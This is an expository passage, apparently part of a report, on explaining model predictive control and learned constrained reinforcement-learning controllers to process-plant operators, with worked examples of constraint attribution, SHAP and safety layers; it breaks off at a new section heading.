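By the early 2000s, control rooms already had much of the information operators need, but in a form they could hardly use. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) carried out a cognitive task analysis, a study of what a job requires people to notice, work out and decide. They found that the displays of the time spread tables of numbers over several pages and did not effectively help operators monitor, diagnose or control model predictive control (MPC).

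*Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare slides that presents the project as a case study, includes one of these screens. It covers a single controlled variable, the temperature of a catalyst bed in a refinery. Its thirty or so entries include a measured value of 579.3, a predicted steady value of 581.36, limits of 400 and 600, and a "linear objective coefficient" of −1.00. An operator who asks why the temperature is rising can find the answer there, because a negative coefficient means the controller is set to maximise that variable. But the operator has to know the convention, find the right page and pick out one number from the rest. The controllers in the case study had 20 to 30 controlled variables and 6 to 8 manipulated ones.

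Guerlain and colleagues designed a new display, the MPC Elucidator, to make this information visible at a glance. An overview lists alerts and shows the recent trend of each variable as a small graph, along with what the optimiser has been doing to it. Next to the graphs, symbols show the state of each variable:

- its value relative to the limits set by the operator and the wider limits set by the engineers;
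- whether it is close to a limit or beyond one;
- whether a valve is fully open or closed and can do no more;
- whether the controller is trying to raise the variable, lower it or bring it to a resting value.

The design also included a log of performance over time and a what-if function for trying a change before making it. Guerlain and colleagues conclude that good interface design can make advanced automation simpler to operate and easier to understand.

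*Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, 2021) reports, based on conversations with industry contacts, that companies had not adopted the Elucidator as widely as expected. It also found that many of the original problems remained in commercial MPC packages almost two decades later, and that popular products still relied on static tables and message logs.

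### Finding one cause among 108 variables

Elnawawi and colleagues studied the MPC of a fluid catalytic cracking unit at the Burnaby Refinery in British Columbia. The unit breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as gasoline. Its controller has 44 manipulated and feedforward variables (the latter are disturbances it can measure but not change) and 64 controlled variables. Each of the 108 variables has a measured value, a target, an upper limit and a lower limit, so a complete set of plots would contain more than 400 lines. Nobody can compare that many on one screen, and when the plots are spread over several pages, people lose track of how the variables relate.

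The controller first uses a linear program to choose the most profitable steady-state targets within the limits, and a dynamic stage then plans the moves towards them. For each manipulated variable that is free to move, the controller can hold one controlled variable at a limit. The solution therefore always lies on a set of limits, and which limits are in that set largely determines what the controller does next.

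A person can change that set without realising the consequences. Operators sometimes narrow a variable's limits, which engineers call clamping, because an instrument is faulty or local conditions are unusual. Those conditions may last days or weeks, and people may forget to restore the normal limits afterwards. Each wrongly clamped variable can remove one degree of freedom, and the controller may then have to make a less desirable move, such as cutting the feed rate. In a two-variable illustration by Elnawawi and colleagues, clamping one limit reverses the direction of the best move for one of the manipulated variables. An operator may therefore see the feed rate fall because a colleague narrowed an apparently unrelated limit last week.

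One of their case studies begins with that symptom. In about 32 hours of minute-by-minute data, the target for the feed rate left its upper limit, where the controller normally holds it. An engineer follows these steps to find the reason.

1. Choose a time window that includes both normal and abnormal operation.
2. Draw a map with one row per variable, in which colours show whether the variable was free, at its upper limit, at its lower limit or given up as impossible to control.
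3. Remove every variable whose status did not change, since it probably did not contribute directly.
4. Group the remaining rows by similarity and look for changes that coincide with the fall in feed rate.
5. Check which of these variables affect one another, using the controller's own table of gains. A gain is how far a controlled variable eventually moves when a manipulated variable rises by one unit.
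6. Use knowledge of the process to decide which candidate is the root cause.

This procedure makes the search much shorter, but it needs exported data and a clustering algorithm, so it suits an engineer investigating an incident afterwards better than an operator dealing with one. The last step also requires knowledge that the data do not contain. Elnawawi and colleagues plot a column's pressure difference, which was sometimes at its limit and sometimes free. To tell whether either condition is abnormal, a person has to know which variables the designers meant the controller to hold at their limits and which valves it should normally use to do so.

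### Switching off, giving in and working around

Forbes and colleagues describe two bad outcomes that are possible with MPC in general when operators can't get answers, though they don't say how common either is. Some operators switch MPC off each time they do not understand a move and may leave it off for the rest of the shift. Others hand all responsibility to MPC and blame it for every process problem. Both can happen even when the controller performs well.

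Operators can also leave the controller on but restrict what it can adjust, which is less visible than switching it off. In *Switching off*, Boder recalls visiting an oil refinery where operators had turned off a large optimisation scheme for a catalytic cracker and left it off for quite a while. Over time, they had clamped most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, and many of those on product quality and safety, leaving almost nothing for the optimiser to adjust. Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the business, calls this the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers. Clamping gives operators back something like the setpoint control they are used to, but it also produces the odd compensating moves that Elnawawi and colleagues describe. Those moves probably give operators another reason to distrust the controller.

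Operators turn off some controllers for reasons that better explanations would not fix. Boder's list of causes includes models that no longer match the plant, poor tuning, and designers leaving out limits that matter to operators. Some operators prefer to run the unit themselves. Others missed the training because they were on leave or normally work outside the control room. The size of the controller also matters, because operators tend to switch all of it off when they could have isolated the faulty part.

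Operators are sometimes right to override the controller. Ranjan and Kaisare, in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control* (2020), note that MPC actions can be completely inappropriate after a failure or disturbance, and that plants occasionally run in conditions the designers never considered. An explanation that only makes operators more willing to accept the controller's actions could therefore do harm. It also has to help them distinguish unusual but correct actions from wrong ones.

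*Plant + Control System + Human* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2003) gives an example of a wrong control move, made by a simple temperature loop rather than MPC. It comes from research on refineries that included more than a week of formal observation at more than five sites. In a catalytic cracker, a failing blower cut the combustion air by half and the temperature fell. The loop responds to a low temperature by adding hot catalyst, which is correct when the air supply is normal. With half the air, more catalyst lowers the temperature further. The official plant procedure told the operator to enter an abnormally low temperature setpoint so that the loop would not add catalyst. To do this in time, the operator had to know the hidden assumption that the air supply was normal and predict that the loop would add catalyst.

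An operator who has handed everything over to the optimiser may have to take control back at a bad moment. Krebsbach and Musliner describe advanced control in refineries as all or nothing. The operator takes no part in the functions it controls until it is turned off, and is then in charge of everything. The situation can deteriorate quickly at that point, because the optimiser has been holding the plant close to several limits, where profit is highest. Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC*, a trade-press article, quotes the view that operators soon lose their feel for how far to move the manipulated variables themselves.

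The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows that operators with a mistaken diagnosis may override the part of the system that is working. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the automation worked correctly, but a relief valve stuck open and the controllers had no indication of it. No instrument showed the level of coolant in the reactor. The operators believed that the valve was closed and the water level too high, so they discounted gauges that suggested otherwise and overrode an emergency pump. The accident did not involve optimising control, so it does not indicate how risky MPC is.

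Ranjan and Kaisare note that few studies have tried to measure the difficulties operators have with MPC, and they built a test environment to do so. It simulates two reactors and a separator, with nine measurements and nine valves, and places MPC above ordinary control loops. The software records every keystroke and mouse movement, and researchers can add eye trackers or sensors of brain activity. Researchers could distinguish justified overrides from those caused by misunderstanding, because they would know which faults they had introduced.

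### What changes when the controller is learned

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write that owners and operators of systems run by learned controllers want reassurance about the purpose of a controller's actions, especially if it has found an unexpected way of doing the job. After an error, they also need to find its cause. This is the view of reinforcement-learning researchers rather than a survey result, but it agrees with the MPC accounts, in which the dryer operator does not know the purpose of the controller's actions and the engineer at Burnaby is looking for the cause of a failure.

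Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also observe that safety limits often go unstated because everyone assumes them. This resembles Boder's missing constraints. With MPC, an engineer can find a missing limit by reading the list of variables. A learned policy may stay within an unstated limit for months because the training data rarely went near it, and then cross it when conditions change. Operators therefore have good reason to ask which limits engineers included in training, as well as which one is affecting the plant now.

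Unfamiliar behaviour may also make operators reluctant to use a controller, even when nothing is wrong. Lademann and colleagues expected this of the heating controller at the ETA Research Factory, though they did not report asking any operators. They also note that industrial energy systems keep changing as equipment ages, companies add components and electricity tariffs change. Engineers may have to retrain the controller as a result. The retrained controller may not behave as operators have learned to expect, so an operator returning from leave would need to know what had changed.

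*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* reports evidence from users themselves. It is a guidebook from the EXPLAIN Project, which was EU-funded, had 15 partners and ran from 2022 to 2025. The project developed prototypes for pulp mills, mineral processing, power plants and electronics factories, and tested them with their intended users. These systems forecast process values, flagged anomalies or inspected images, but did not control a plant, so the findings show what industrial users want from machine learning in general.

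At a power plant, operators tried a dashboard that flagged anomalies and offered several kinds of explanation. They found feature importance, which shows how much each measurement contributed to the warning, the most helpful because it could direct a field operator to the right place. They also valued seeing a signal's expected behavior next to its actual behavior, a comparison their existing systems do not provide. They found similar past events useful too, particularly when the dashboard linked them to logbook entries suggesting a solution. They wanted these explanations on demand rather than permanently on the screen.

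Users who worked with forecasts needed to know how certain a prediction was, though not all of them understood the shaded band that showed it. They found an overview of sensor trends more useful than a list of models. Past cases helped in principle, but the prototype confused people by drawing old trends on top of current ones. Predictions were harder to judge because a change in a pulp digester can take several hours to have a visible effect. The project also found that operators think in terms of causes, whereas feature importance often reflects correlations. Operators may therefore mistake a list of influential measurements for an answer to "why".

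The power-plant operators also insisted that AI should only raise alerts and leave the judgement to them. A learned controller that adjusts equipment every three minutes cannot work that way. The nearest equivalent is to let operators override it, set its limits and see early enough when they need to step in.

### Operators, engineers and managers

People in different jobs need different answers about the same controller. Forbes and colleagues describe three levels of MPC monitoring. Managers check every three to six months whether the controller is being used and what it earns. Engineers examine the core technology, such as the plant models, monthly or quarterly. Operations staff check daily or weekly how much of the time the controller is in service and whether the basic control loops beneath it work. On shift, operators also have to decide within minutes whether to accept an action.

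An explanation that suits one group may not help another. The coloured constraint map from Burnaby helps an engineer decide which limit to restore or which model to repair. An operator with a falling feed rate needs to know which limit is responsible and whether it is safe to wait. A manager deciding whether to keep the controller needs to know what the plant loses when operators turn it off.

The division of authority also affects what operators need to know. Boder reports that most plants let operators change limits and remove non-critical variables, while a few lock some of the limits. Locking prevents clamping, but it takes away a tool that good operators use creatively. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* reports that operators usually check the moves that MPC proposes before implementing them, whereas Krebsbach and Musliner saw controllers that acted without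 the operator. An operator who approves each move needs to know the reason for it before approving it, while one who supervises an automatic controller needs to know which moves deserve attention.

The questions below combine the MPC accounts with what users of other industrial AI asked for, and are not survey results. Operators ask all of them during a shift. Engineers return to the questions about causes and limits after the shift, when they have more data and time, and managers are mainly interested in the last question.

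| Operator's question | Information needed | Why a learned CMDP policy makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | The current settings, recent changes, and whether the policy or a fallback controller is in charge | A mask or safety layer may have changed the action that the policy proposed |
| Why? | The goal of the action and the conditions that led to it, as causes and effects | The network uses all its measurements at once and has no readable steps |
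| Why not my usual action? | The expected results of both actions, side by side | The policy normally outputs only its own choice, so the comparison needs a simulator or separate estimates of reward and cost |
| Which limit is binding? | The limits that are holding performance down, and how much of each allowance remains | Limits apply to averages or totals, and the multipliers usually stay in the training program |
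| What will happen next? | The expected course of the main variables, the next likely moves, and how certain both are | The policy produces no forecast and may choose some actions at random |
| When should I intervene? | The conditions the controller was trained for, signs that the plant has left them, and the time left to act | The policy contains no stated assumptions that an operator could check |
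| What changes if I move a limit? | The new actions, and the effect on reward and on every other cost | A fixed policy does not respond to a new cost limit until engineers retrain it, whereas MPC uses a new limit at its next calculation |

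## Can an explanation say which constraint drove an action?

Engineers can often identify which constraint made a controller choose one action over another, but only if they keep separate estimates of the reward and of each cost. The methods for learned controllers come from reinforcement-learning research and small simulations, not from formal CMDP controllers in working plants. Refinery engineers already use a comparable technique for model predictive control (MPC).

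### Separate values for reward and cost

A critic is a network trained alongside the policy to estimate how much reward or cost will follow from a state or an action. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constrained learning usually uses one critic for reward and another for cost. Roy and colleagues worked with up to five constraints and trained a critic for each.

For an action a in state s, Q_r(s, a) is the expected discounted reward if the controller takes that action now and follows its usual policy afterwards. Q_k(s, a) is the corresponding figure for cost k. Lagrangian training supplies a price λ_k for each cost, and the priced value of the action is:

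Q_r(s, a) − Σ_k λ_k Q_k(s, a)

The action with the highest penalized value is best by the standard used in training. The terms add up exactly only if all the critics use the same discount factor.

A single critic trained on the reward with weighted constraint penalties included would rank actions the same way, but nobody could split its output into wear, temperature and earnings. Its estimates would also go out of date whenever a penalty weight changed. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) avoids this by using one network with separate outputs for reward and cost. When the penalty weight changes, both estimates are still valid and the program only has to reweight them.

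### Temperature decides between two actions

Suppose a controller can take action A or action B. The multiplier is 1 for wear and 12 for time over temperature.

| | Reward value | Expected wear | Expected over-temperature | Priced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 50 | 2 | 0.4 | 50 − 2 − 4.8 = 43.2 |
| Action B | 47 | 1 | 0.1 | 47 − 1 − 1.2 = 44.8 |
| B compared with A, after pricing | −3 | +1 | +3.6 | +1.6 |

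The controller chooses B, although A has the higher reward. To find out why, an engineer can remove one cost term at a time and rank the actions again. Without the temperature term, A scores 48 and B scores 46, so A ranks first. Without the wear term, B still ranks first, with 45.8 to A's 45.2. The temperature term therefore decided the choice, and the wear term only widened B's margin.

Researchers call this approach reward decomposition. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how a designer splits the reward into terms with recognisable meanings before training, so that the value of each action splits into the same terms. The survey adds that these explanations may help laypeople see how objectives influence a policy, but that further steps are needed before anyone can act on them. An operator who learns that the controller chose an action because of temperature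 still does not know whether to check a sensor, add cooling or leave the controller alone.

The bottom row of the table is a reward difference explanation, which compares two actions term by term. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also covers a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. B has one disadvantage, worth 3 units of reward. The temperature advantage of 3.6 outweighs it alone and the wear advantage of 1 does not, so the shorter explanation includes only temperature.

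Sometimes no single constraint determines the choice. If B's reward value were 46, B would still win, by 43.8 to 43.2, but A would win if either cost were removed, so both constraints would be necessary for B to win. If B's reward value were 49.5, B would win with either cost removed and lose only if both were removed. A screen that always showed one constraint as the reason would mislead operators in both cases.

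The same calculation works for a controller trained with fixed penalties. At the ETA Research Factory, separate estimates for temperature, electricity and switching might have shown which term led the controller to keep charging and discharging the storage tank.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

The critics' estimates may be wrong. If A's true over-temperature value were 0.25 instead of 0.4, A would be worth 45.0 and would beat B. *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (2024), a paper on power grids, warns that cost critics are inaccurate because future costs are uncertain and the estimates are biased. An algorithm that relies on them can overestimate how well it meets its limits. An explanation from the same critic would repeat the error and understate that constraint's importance.

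The runaway multipliers that Roy and colleagues found can also destabilize the critic. When they required a simulated character never to touch the ground, an impossible constraint, for 7.5 million training steps, the critic's error diverged and performance collapsed. In a plant, a mistyped limit that no policy can meet could have the same effect, and the critic's value estimates would then be useless for explaining the controller's actions.

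The multiplier may be wrong too, because multipliers can oscillate during training. In the example, B comes out ahead only when the temperature multiplier is above about 6.7. If an engineer saved the multiplier when it was 6, the calculation would put A ahead, 45.6 to 45.4, even though the trained policy takes B. Showing the range of multipliers over which the choice holds would be safer than showing a single value.

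Even correct values may not match what the policy does, because the policy is usually a separate network trained, perhaps imperfectly, from the critics. Before using the breakdown, the software should check that the action taken has the highest priced value. If it does not, the breakdown explains a choice the controller did not make. When the best constrained policy has to mix actions at random, as in the eco and boost example, those actions have equal priced values, so the values cannot explain why the controller picked one of them at a particular moment.

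*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* notes that when a plant has several learned controllers that choose their actions separately, the best joint policy under the best Lagrange multiplier may not be the best policy that satisfies the constraint. When that happens, the multiplier does not fully account for the constraint.

Only solving the problem again without the temperature limit can show what the controller would do without it. Removing the temperature term from the calculation changes a single comparison, so if A wins without the term, the controller might still not choose A without the limit. The critics' estimates are still based on the controller following its present policy after this action, and it learned that policy with the limit in place. If engineers removed the limit and trained the controller again, the new policy might run the plant hotter and cause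 more wear, and the weight on wear might rise from 1 to 4. Even with the other estimates unchanged, A would then score 50 − 8 = 42 and B 47 − 4 = 43, so the controller would still choose B.

### Tracing limits in model predictive control

An MPC with a linear-program optimiser solves the problem again every cycle, so engineers can see which limits are in force at that moment. Elnawawi and colleagues use "active constraint set" for the controlled variables held at a limit and the equal number of manipulated variables still free to move. When engineers commission a controller, they pair each critical controlled variable with the manipulated variable that should normally control it, such as the temperature of a fluid with the steam flow to its heat exchanger. They can later recognise an abnormal set by comparing it with these pairs.

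The set alone does not show which limit moved which valve. The controller's table of gains doesn't show it either, because each gain assumes that all the other manipulated variables stay still. Engineers combine the two in an operation called partial pivoting. Let u be the changes in the free manipulated variables, m the changes in those stuck at limits, y the changes in the controlled variables held at limits and z the changes in those floating between limits. The gain table, split into four blocks, gives:

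y = K₁₁u + K₁₂m

z = K₂₁u + K₂₂m

Pivoting solves the first equation for u and puts the result into the second:

u = K₁₁⁻¹y − K₁₁⁻¹K₁₂m

z = K₂₁K₁₁⁻¹y + (K₂₂ − K₂₁K₁₁⁻¹K₁₂)m

Every variable on the right-hand side is now at a limit. Each coefficient in the equation for u is how far a free variable moves when one of those limits moves by one unit.

Consider an invented reactor whose temperature and feed rate are both at their upper limits. Cooling is free to move, and conversion, the share of raw material that reacts, floats between its limits. One extra unit of cooling lowers the temperature by 1 and conversion by 1. One extra unit of feed raises the temperature by 2 and, with cooling unchanged, raises conversion by 1. Pivoting gives:

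cooling = −temperature + 2 × feed

conversion = temperature − feed

If cooling has risen by 2 units and no disturbance has occurred, the first equation shows that someone may have lowered the temperature limit by 2, raised the feed limit by 1, or made some combination of these changes.

More feed raises conversion in the original table but lowers it in the second equation of the pivoted table, because the controller must add 2 units of cooling to hold the temperature. An operator who learned the plant's responses one valve at a time would expect conversion to move in the wrong direction. Elnawawi and colleagues warn that such sign reversals occur in real controllers, and that a pivoted gain can also become zero, which means the controller no longer uses that variable for that purpose.

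Other parts of the optimiser make it harder to trace an action to a constraint. The optimiser treats limits on manipulated variables as hard and limits on controlled variables as soft. If it can't satisfy all of them, it drops the lowest-ranked controlled variable and solves the problem again, so a limit may be violated because of its rank. A negative economic coefficient normally makes the optimiser raise a variable, but other limits can force it to lower that variable instead. The coefficient of −1.00 on the refinery screen described earlier was therefore a strong hint about why the temperature was rising, but not proof.

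Partial pivoting covers only the steady state the plant is heading towards, not its path over the next few minutes, and it depends on accurate gains. Within those bounds, it shows directly which constraint drove an action. Elnawawi and colleagues describe it as common in industry but little covered in academic research. They also mention a patent by Peterson and others that builds on it to tell operators which limits to relax. A trained CMDP policy does not solve for its limits when it acts, so it has no equivalent list to inspect, and the priced breakdown is the nearest substitute.

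### Explaining the trade-off in plant units

Weighted values are hard for an operator to use, because the operator would have to know how much 3.6 units of weighted over-temperature matter. A plainer explanation of the earlier example leaves out the weights: B yields 3 units less reward, but it halves expected wear and cuts expected over-temperature by three quarters. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) classifies this as a contrastive explanation based on objectives. Other contrastive explanations compare outcomes, such as the states each choice would lead to.

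*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) generates such explanations automatically for planners with several objectives. The software looks for Pareto-optimal alternatives, meaning that no other plan is better on one objective without being worse on another. This keeps the chosen plan from looking good merely because it was compared with a poor one. The software then describes, in the problem's own terms, what the chosen plan gains and gives up compared with each alternative. In a user study, the explanations helped people understand the planner's trade-offs and judge whether its decisions were appropriate. The planner worked on an MDP with competing objectives, so its trade-offs came from preferences rather than from cost limits.

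Yao and colleagues object that these explanations describe how the objectives differ but not why. An operator who learns that B causes less wear still does not know what the controller will do differently over the next hour to reduce it. Their own method runs two complete policies, finds the states in which they take different actions that lead to different states, and groups those states with simple rules. The explanation then lists the changes in order, with their expected effect on outcomes the user has picked, which need not be ones the controller optimises.

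Such a list can become long, so Yao and colleagues use a CMDP to keep it short. The CMDP assigns a cost to every departure from the old policy and limits the total cost. The new policy maximizes reward within that limit. They tested this only on a toy problem and a simulated navigation task, but the idea suits a plant whose operators already know one controller and must learn what retraining has changed. Keeping the explanation short would mean giving up some reward.

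Operators may also ask the counterfactual question of what would have to be different for the controller to choose their preferred action. In the example, the controller would have chosen A if A's expected over-temperature had been below about 0.27. The operator could try to lower it, for instance by cooling the feed, but the threshold is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it.

### A battery limit in a partly hidden problem

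The comparison is harder when the controller cannot observe everything that matters. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the controller acts on probabilities over the possible states. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) studies a simulated robot that searches a grid for a hidden target. The robot receives a reward of 100 for finding the target, 3 for visiting one marked cell and 1 for visiting each of two others. Its battery lasts 12 moves, and the search stops when the robot has barely enough charge to return.

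A user sees the robot's path, asks why it did not visit the cell worth 3, and draws a path to that cell. The software calculates the expected number of times each policy reaches each event, averaging over every possible target position and discounting later events.

| Event | Robot's policy | User's path |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the cell worth 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit the first cell worth 1 | 0.202 | 0 |
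| Visit the second cell worth 1 | 0.354 | 0.684 |
| Find the target | 0.550 | 0.241 |
| Stop because of the battery | 0.346 | 0.559 |

Multiplying the first four rows by their rewards gives about 55.6 for the robot's policy and 24.8 for the user's path. Nearly all of the difference comes from finding the target. Kraske and colleagues propose telling the user that the battery makes the high-value cell unreachable on either path and that the robot's policy finds the target more often.

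The numbers support the second half of that explanation better than the first. The zeros in the top row show that neither path reaches the cell, but they do not show that the battery is the cause. The battery has a weight of zero in the reward and acts only by ending the search, so it has no reward value to compare. Kraske and colleagues used their knowledge of the problem to link the battery to the result. A direct test would be to give the robot a larger battery and see whether it can then reach the cell.

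Their other example shows how hindsight can mislead. After the robot found the target, the user could see a more direct route that would have earned 334 in that run, compared with the robot's 270. But averaged over all the places where the target might have been, the robot's policy was far more likely to find it (a probability of 0.731, compared with 0.296 for the user's route). Plant operators could make the same mistake after an inspection reveals how fouled a pipe was. The comparison with the user's route favours the robot, however, because that route is fixed while the robot's policy responds to new observations, as a real person would. Kraske and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand and did not test them on users.

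### One readable step for each constraint

Another approach builds the constraints into the controller as separate stages, so people can see what each one does to an action. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2024) does this for instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every time step. A neural network outputs a probability distribution over actions. A fixed transformation then squeezes that distribution into the region that one constraint allows, and another does the same for the next constraint. A normalizing flow is a chain of such transformations, each of them reversible.

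The order of the transformations determines which constraint takes priority. If two constraints allow regions that do not overlap, the final action lies in the region allowed by the constraint applied last, so engineers put the most important constraint at the end.

Rietz and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that had to reach targets on a flat map, avoid obstacles and keep its battery above 20 per cent. With a full battery, the battery step allowed almost any move. As the charge fell, the range of allowed moves shrank and shifted towards the nearest charging station. The obstacle step then removed any move that would cause a collision. The agent learned as quickly as one with no constraints and almost never broke a limit, even early in training. An agent trained with Lagrange multipliers learned more slowly and broke many limits at first. The experiment had three repetitions.

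For any action, a screen could show the network's proposal and how it looked after the battery step and after the obstacle step. If the battery step had changed it a lot, the battery would be the reason for the action. But the squeezing shifts actions slightly even when a constraint leaves plenty of room, so a small change is weak evidence that the constraint drove the action. The steps also don't explain the original proposal, because the network that produced it is still a black box.

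Applying this method to a plant would be difficult because engineers have to know in advance which actions each constraint allows in every state, and the method so far handles only simple convex regions such as boxes and ellipsoids. It can easily handle a limit on how fast a valve may move, but not a limit on average emissions over a month, because no single action breaks the emissions limit.

### When another layer changes the action

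Where a safety layer corrects the policy's actions, explaining the policy alone is not enough. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, tried such a layer on a simulated polymerisation reactor that can overheat and run away. Every half hour the policy proposes a change in the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction, and a change in coolant temperature. A second network predicts the cost c(s, a) of that action, and the layer adjusts the action in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest:

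corrected action = a − η∇c(s, a)

Here ∇c is the slope of the cost with respect to the action, and η sets the size of the correction. The cost is the sum of the errors in polymer concentration and temperature, so the layer reduces distance from the setpoints rather than enforcing a CMDP limit.

The correction layer can affect performance more than the policy does. Durkin and colleagues scored controllers on a scale where 0 was the worst run in the training data and 100 the best. The data came from ordinary proportional-integral controllers. In the hardest task, a policy that imitated those controllers scored 4.7 alone and 66.9 with the layer. An explanation of the policy network would not have accounted for that improvement. With a stronger policy, the layer raised the score only from 88.4 to 88.9.

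The reason for a correction also depends on the cost model. Durkin and colleagues compared an ordinary neural network with one restricted to be convex in the action, so that its cost surface had a single lowest region. The ordinary network predicted costs more accurately, with an average error of 0.47 against 2.20, but the convex one gave better control. For coolant temperature, the two often led to corrections in opposite directions. An explanation such as "the layer changed the coolant temperature to reduce the cost" could therefore correctly describe the software's calculation even if the change did not reduce the reactor's actual cost.

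Operators need to see both the policy's proposal and the correction layer's change to it. A useful entry might read, "Policy proposed coolant up 2.0 K. Correction reduced this to 0.5 K because of predicted temperature error." Without the proposed 2.0 K, an operator might think the policy is more cautious than it is, and would not notice if the layer had started correcting its proposals at every step. Such constant correction could mean that the plant has moved away from the conditions in the training data.

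The last part of that entry would need a small change to the design. Durkin and colleagues train one model on the combined cost, so it cannot show whether temperature or polymer concentration caused a correction. With a separate model for each, the slope of the combined cost would be the sum of the two models' slopes, so the correction would split exactly into a part for each. If the software then trimmed the action to stay within the equipment's range, the split would no longer be exact, and the screen would have to show the trimming as a separate change.

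## Can a neural-network controller be explained after it has been trained?

Engineers can learn a good deal about a trained network without interpreting its weights. They can change its inputs and watch its output, or simulate its chosen action alongside the one an operator would have preferred. But an explanation produced this way can sound right and still misdescribe the policy. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the policy responds to. The evidence comes mainly from simulations of learned controllers that handle limits through penalties or blocked actions, and from model predictive control (MPC). None of it concerns a formal constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) controller.

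### A compressed-air system

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a controller for a tool factory's compressed-air system. The system has about 5 m³ of storage and three 30 kW compressors, two with variable speed and one that is either off or running at a fixed speed. Their simulator calculates the tank pressure from the air flowing in and out, and its parameters come from about two weeks of factory measurements taken every five seconds.

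The policy observes the pressure, the current level of each compressor and a forecast of air demand. The forecast covers one, three or five steps of five seconds each, so it extends at most 25 seconds ahead. The policy outputs a setpoint for each compressor, and lower-level controllers carry out these setpoints.

Limits enter training as penalties:

R = −(energy cost + pressure penalty + switching penalty)

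The pressure penalty grows as the pressure rises above a reference value. The switching penalty applies when a fixed-speed compressor exceeds its hourly allowance of starts and stops. Bezold and colleagues chose the weights in preliminary trials and used no cost limits or Lagrange multipliers. The published formula has no term for pressure that is too low, so it does not explain why the policy keeps the pressure up instead of switching everything off.

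Bezold and colleagues compared the policy with the factory's installed controller, whose logic is proprietary. In a simulation of one representative day of real demand, the policy held a lower average pressure than the installed controller had, stayed within the 8-bar limit and used about 4 per cent less energy. They leave a comparison over more days to later research.

### Changing the inputs by hand

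The simplest of their three tests is to make up a situation, feed it to the network and read the output. They held the pressure at 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 or 8.3 bar and raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. The requested airflow rose with forecast demand and was higher at lower pressures. The response was smooth with one compressor, but with three it jumped at the demand levels where the policy switched on another compressor.

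An operator could use these curves to see what the controller would do if demand rose. They are faithful because they are the network's own output, but they cover few situations. Four of the five pressures are at or above the 8-bar limit, so the curves mostly describe the edge of the permitted range. The network also has a recurrent memory, and testing it on isolated inputs does not show how the preceding minutes would change its response.

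### Measuring sensitivity

Gradient analysis measures how much the action changes when one input changes very slightly. For input j in state s, the sensitivity is:

g_j(s) = |∂π(s)/∂s_j|

Bezold and colleagues averaged this over 800 random states. Pressure ranked first in every setup. With one compressor, the policy responded to almost nothing else. With three, the next forecast value mattered slightly more. The compressors' own levels had little effect.

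*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* calls an average of this kind a global explanation, because it describes the policy as a whole. An operator who asks why a compressor has just started needs a local explanation, which covers one action in one state. The averages also leave out direction, because the formula takes the absolute value.

Even a local gradient can mislead when the equipment switches on and off. Suppose the fixed-speed compressor starts when the network's output passes 0.5. If the output is 0.3, a small change in pressure will not start the compressor even when the gradient is steep, but if the output is 0.499, the same change can start it even when the gradient is very shallow.

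### Dividing an output among the inputs

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides one output among the inputs so that the shares add up exactly. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, treating each input as a player that can be present or absent. Because the network requires a value for every input, the software replaces absent inputs with values from a set of background states, runs the network repeatedly and averages the results.

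Suppose a compressor's output averages 0.50 over the background states. It averages 0.70 with the actual pressure and a random forecast, and 0.60 with the actual forecast and a random pressure. With both actual values, it is 0.90. Pressure adds 0.20 if the software fills it in first and 0.30 if second, so its share is the average, 0.25. The forecast adds 0.10 if filled in first and 0.20 if second, so its share is 0.15. The two shares add up to 0.40, the difference between the average output and the actual one.

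With n inputs, the share of input j is a weighted average over every set S of the other inputs:

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

Here f(S) is the average output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The largest compressor setup has nine inputs, which give 512 possible sets. Thirty inputs would give more than a billion, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

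Bezold and colleagues used 1,024 random background states to explain the policy's output in 120 others. Pressure again had the largest share, usually followed by the next forecast value. Low pressure pushed the output up and high pressure pushed it down. The same pattern held in nine individual cases that combined low, normal and high pressure with three levels of demand. When the fixed-speed compressor was off, its status tended to lower the total output. Bezold and colleagues call this counterintuitive and explain it only tentatively.

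These shares leave several of the operator's questions unanswered. Bezold and colleagues explained the sum of all the compressor setpoints, so the shares can't show why one compressor is running and another is not. The shares also explain how the action differs from an average over random states, whereas an operator would compare it with the usual action.

The shares also do not show which limit mattered. Bezold and colleagues read the lower output at high pressure as a sign that the policy has learned the pressure limits and also that compressing air takes more energy at high pressure. Either reason would give pressure the same negative share, and distinguishing them would require separate estimates of reward and cost.

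### Checking an attribution

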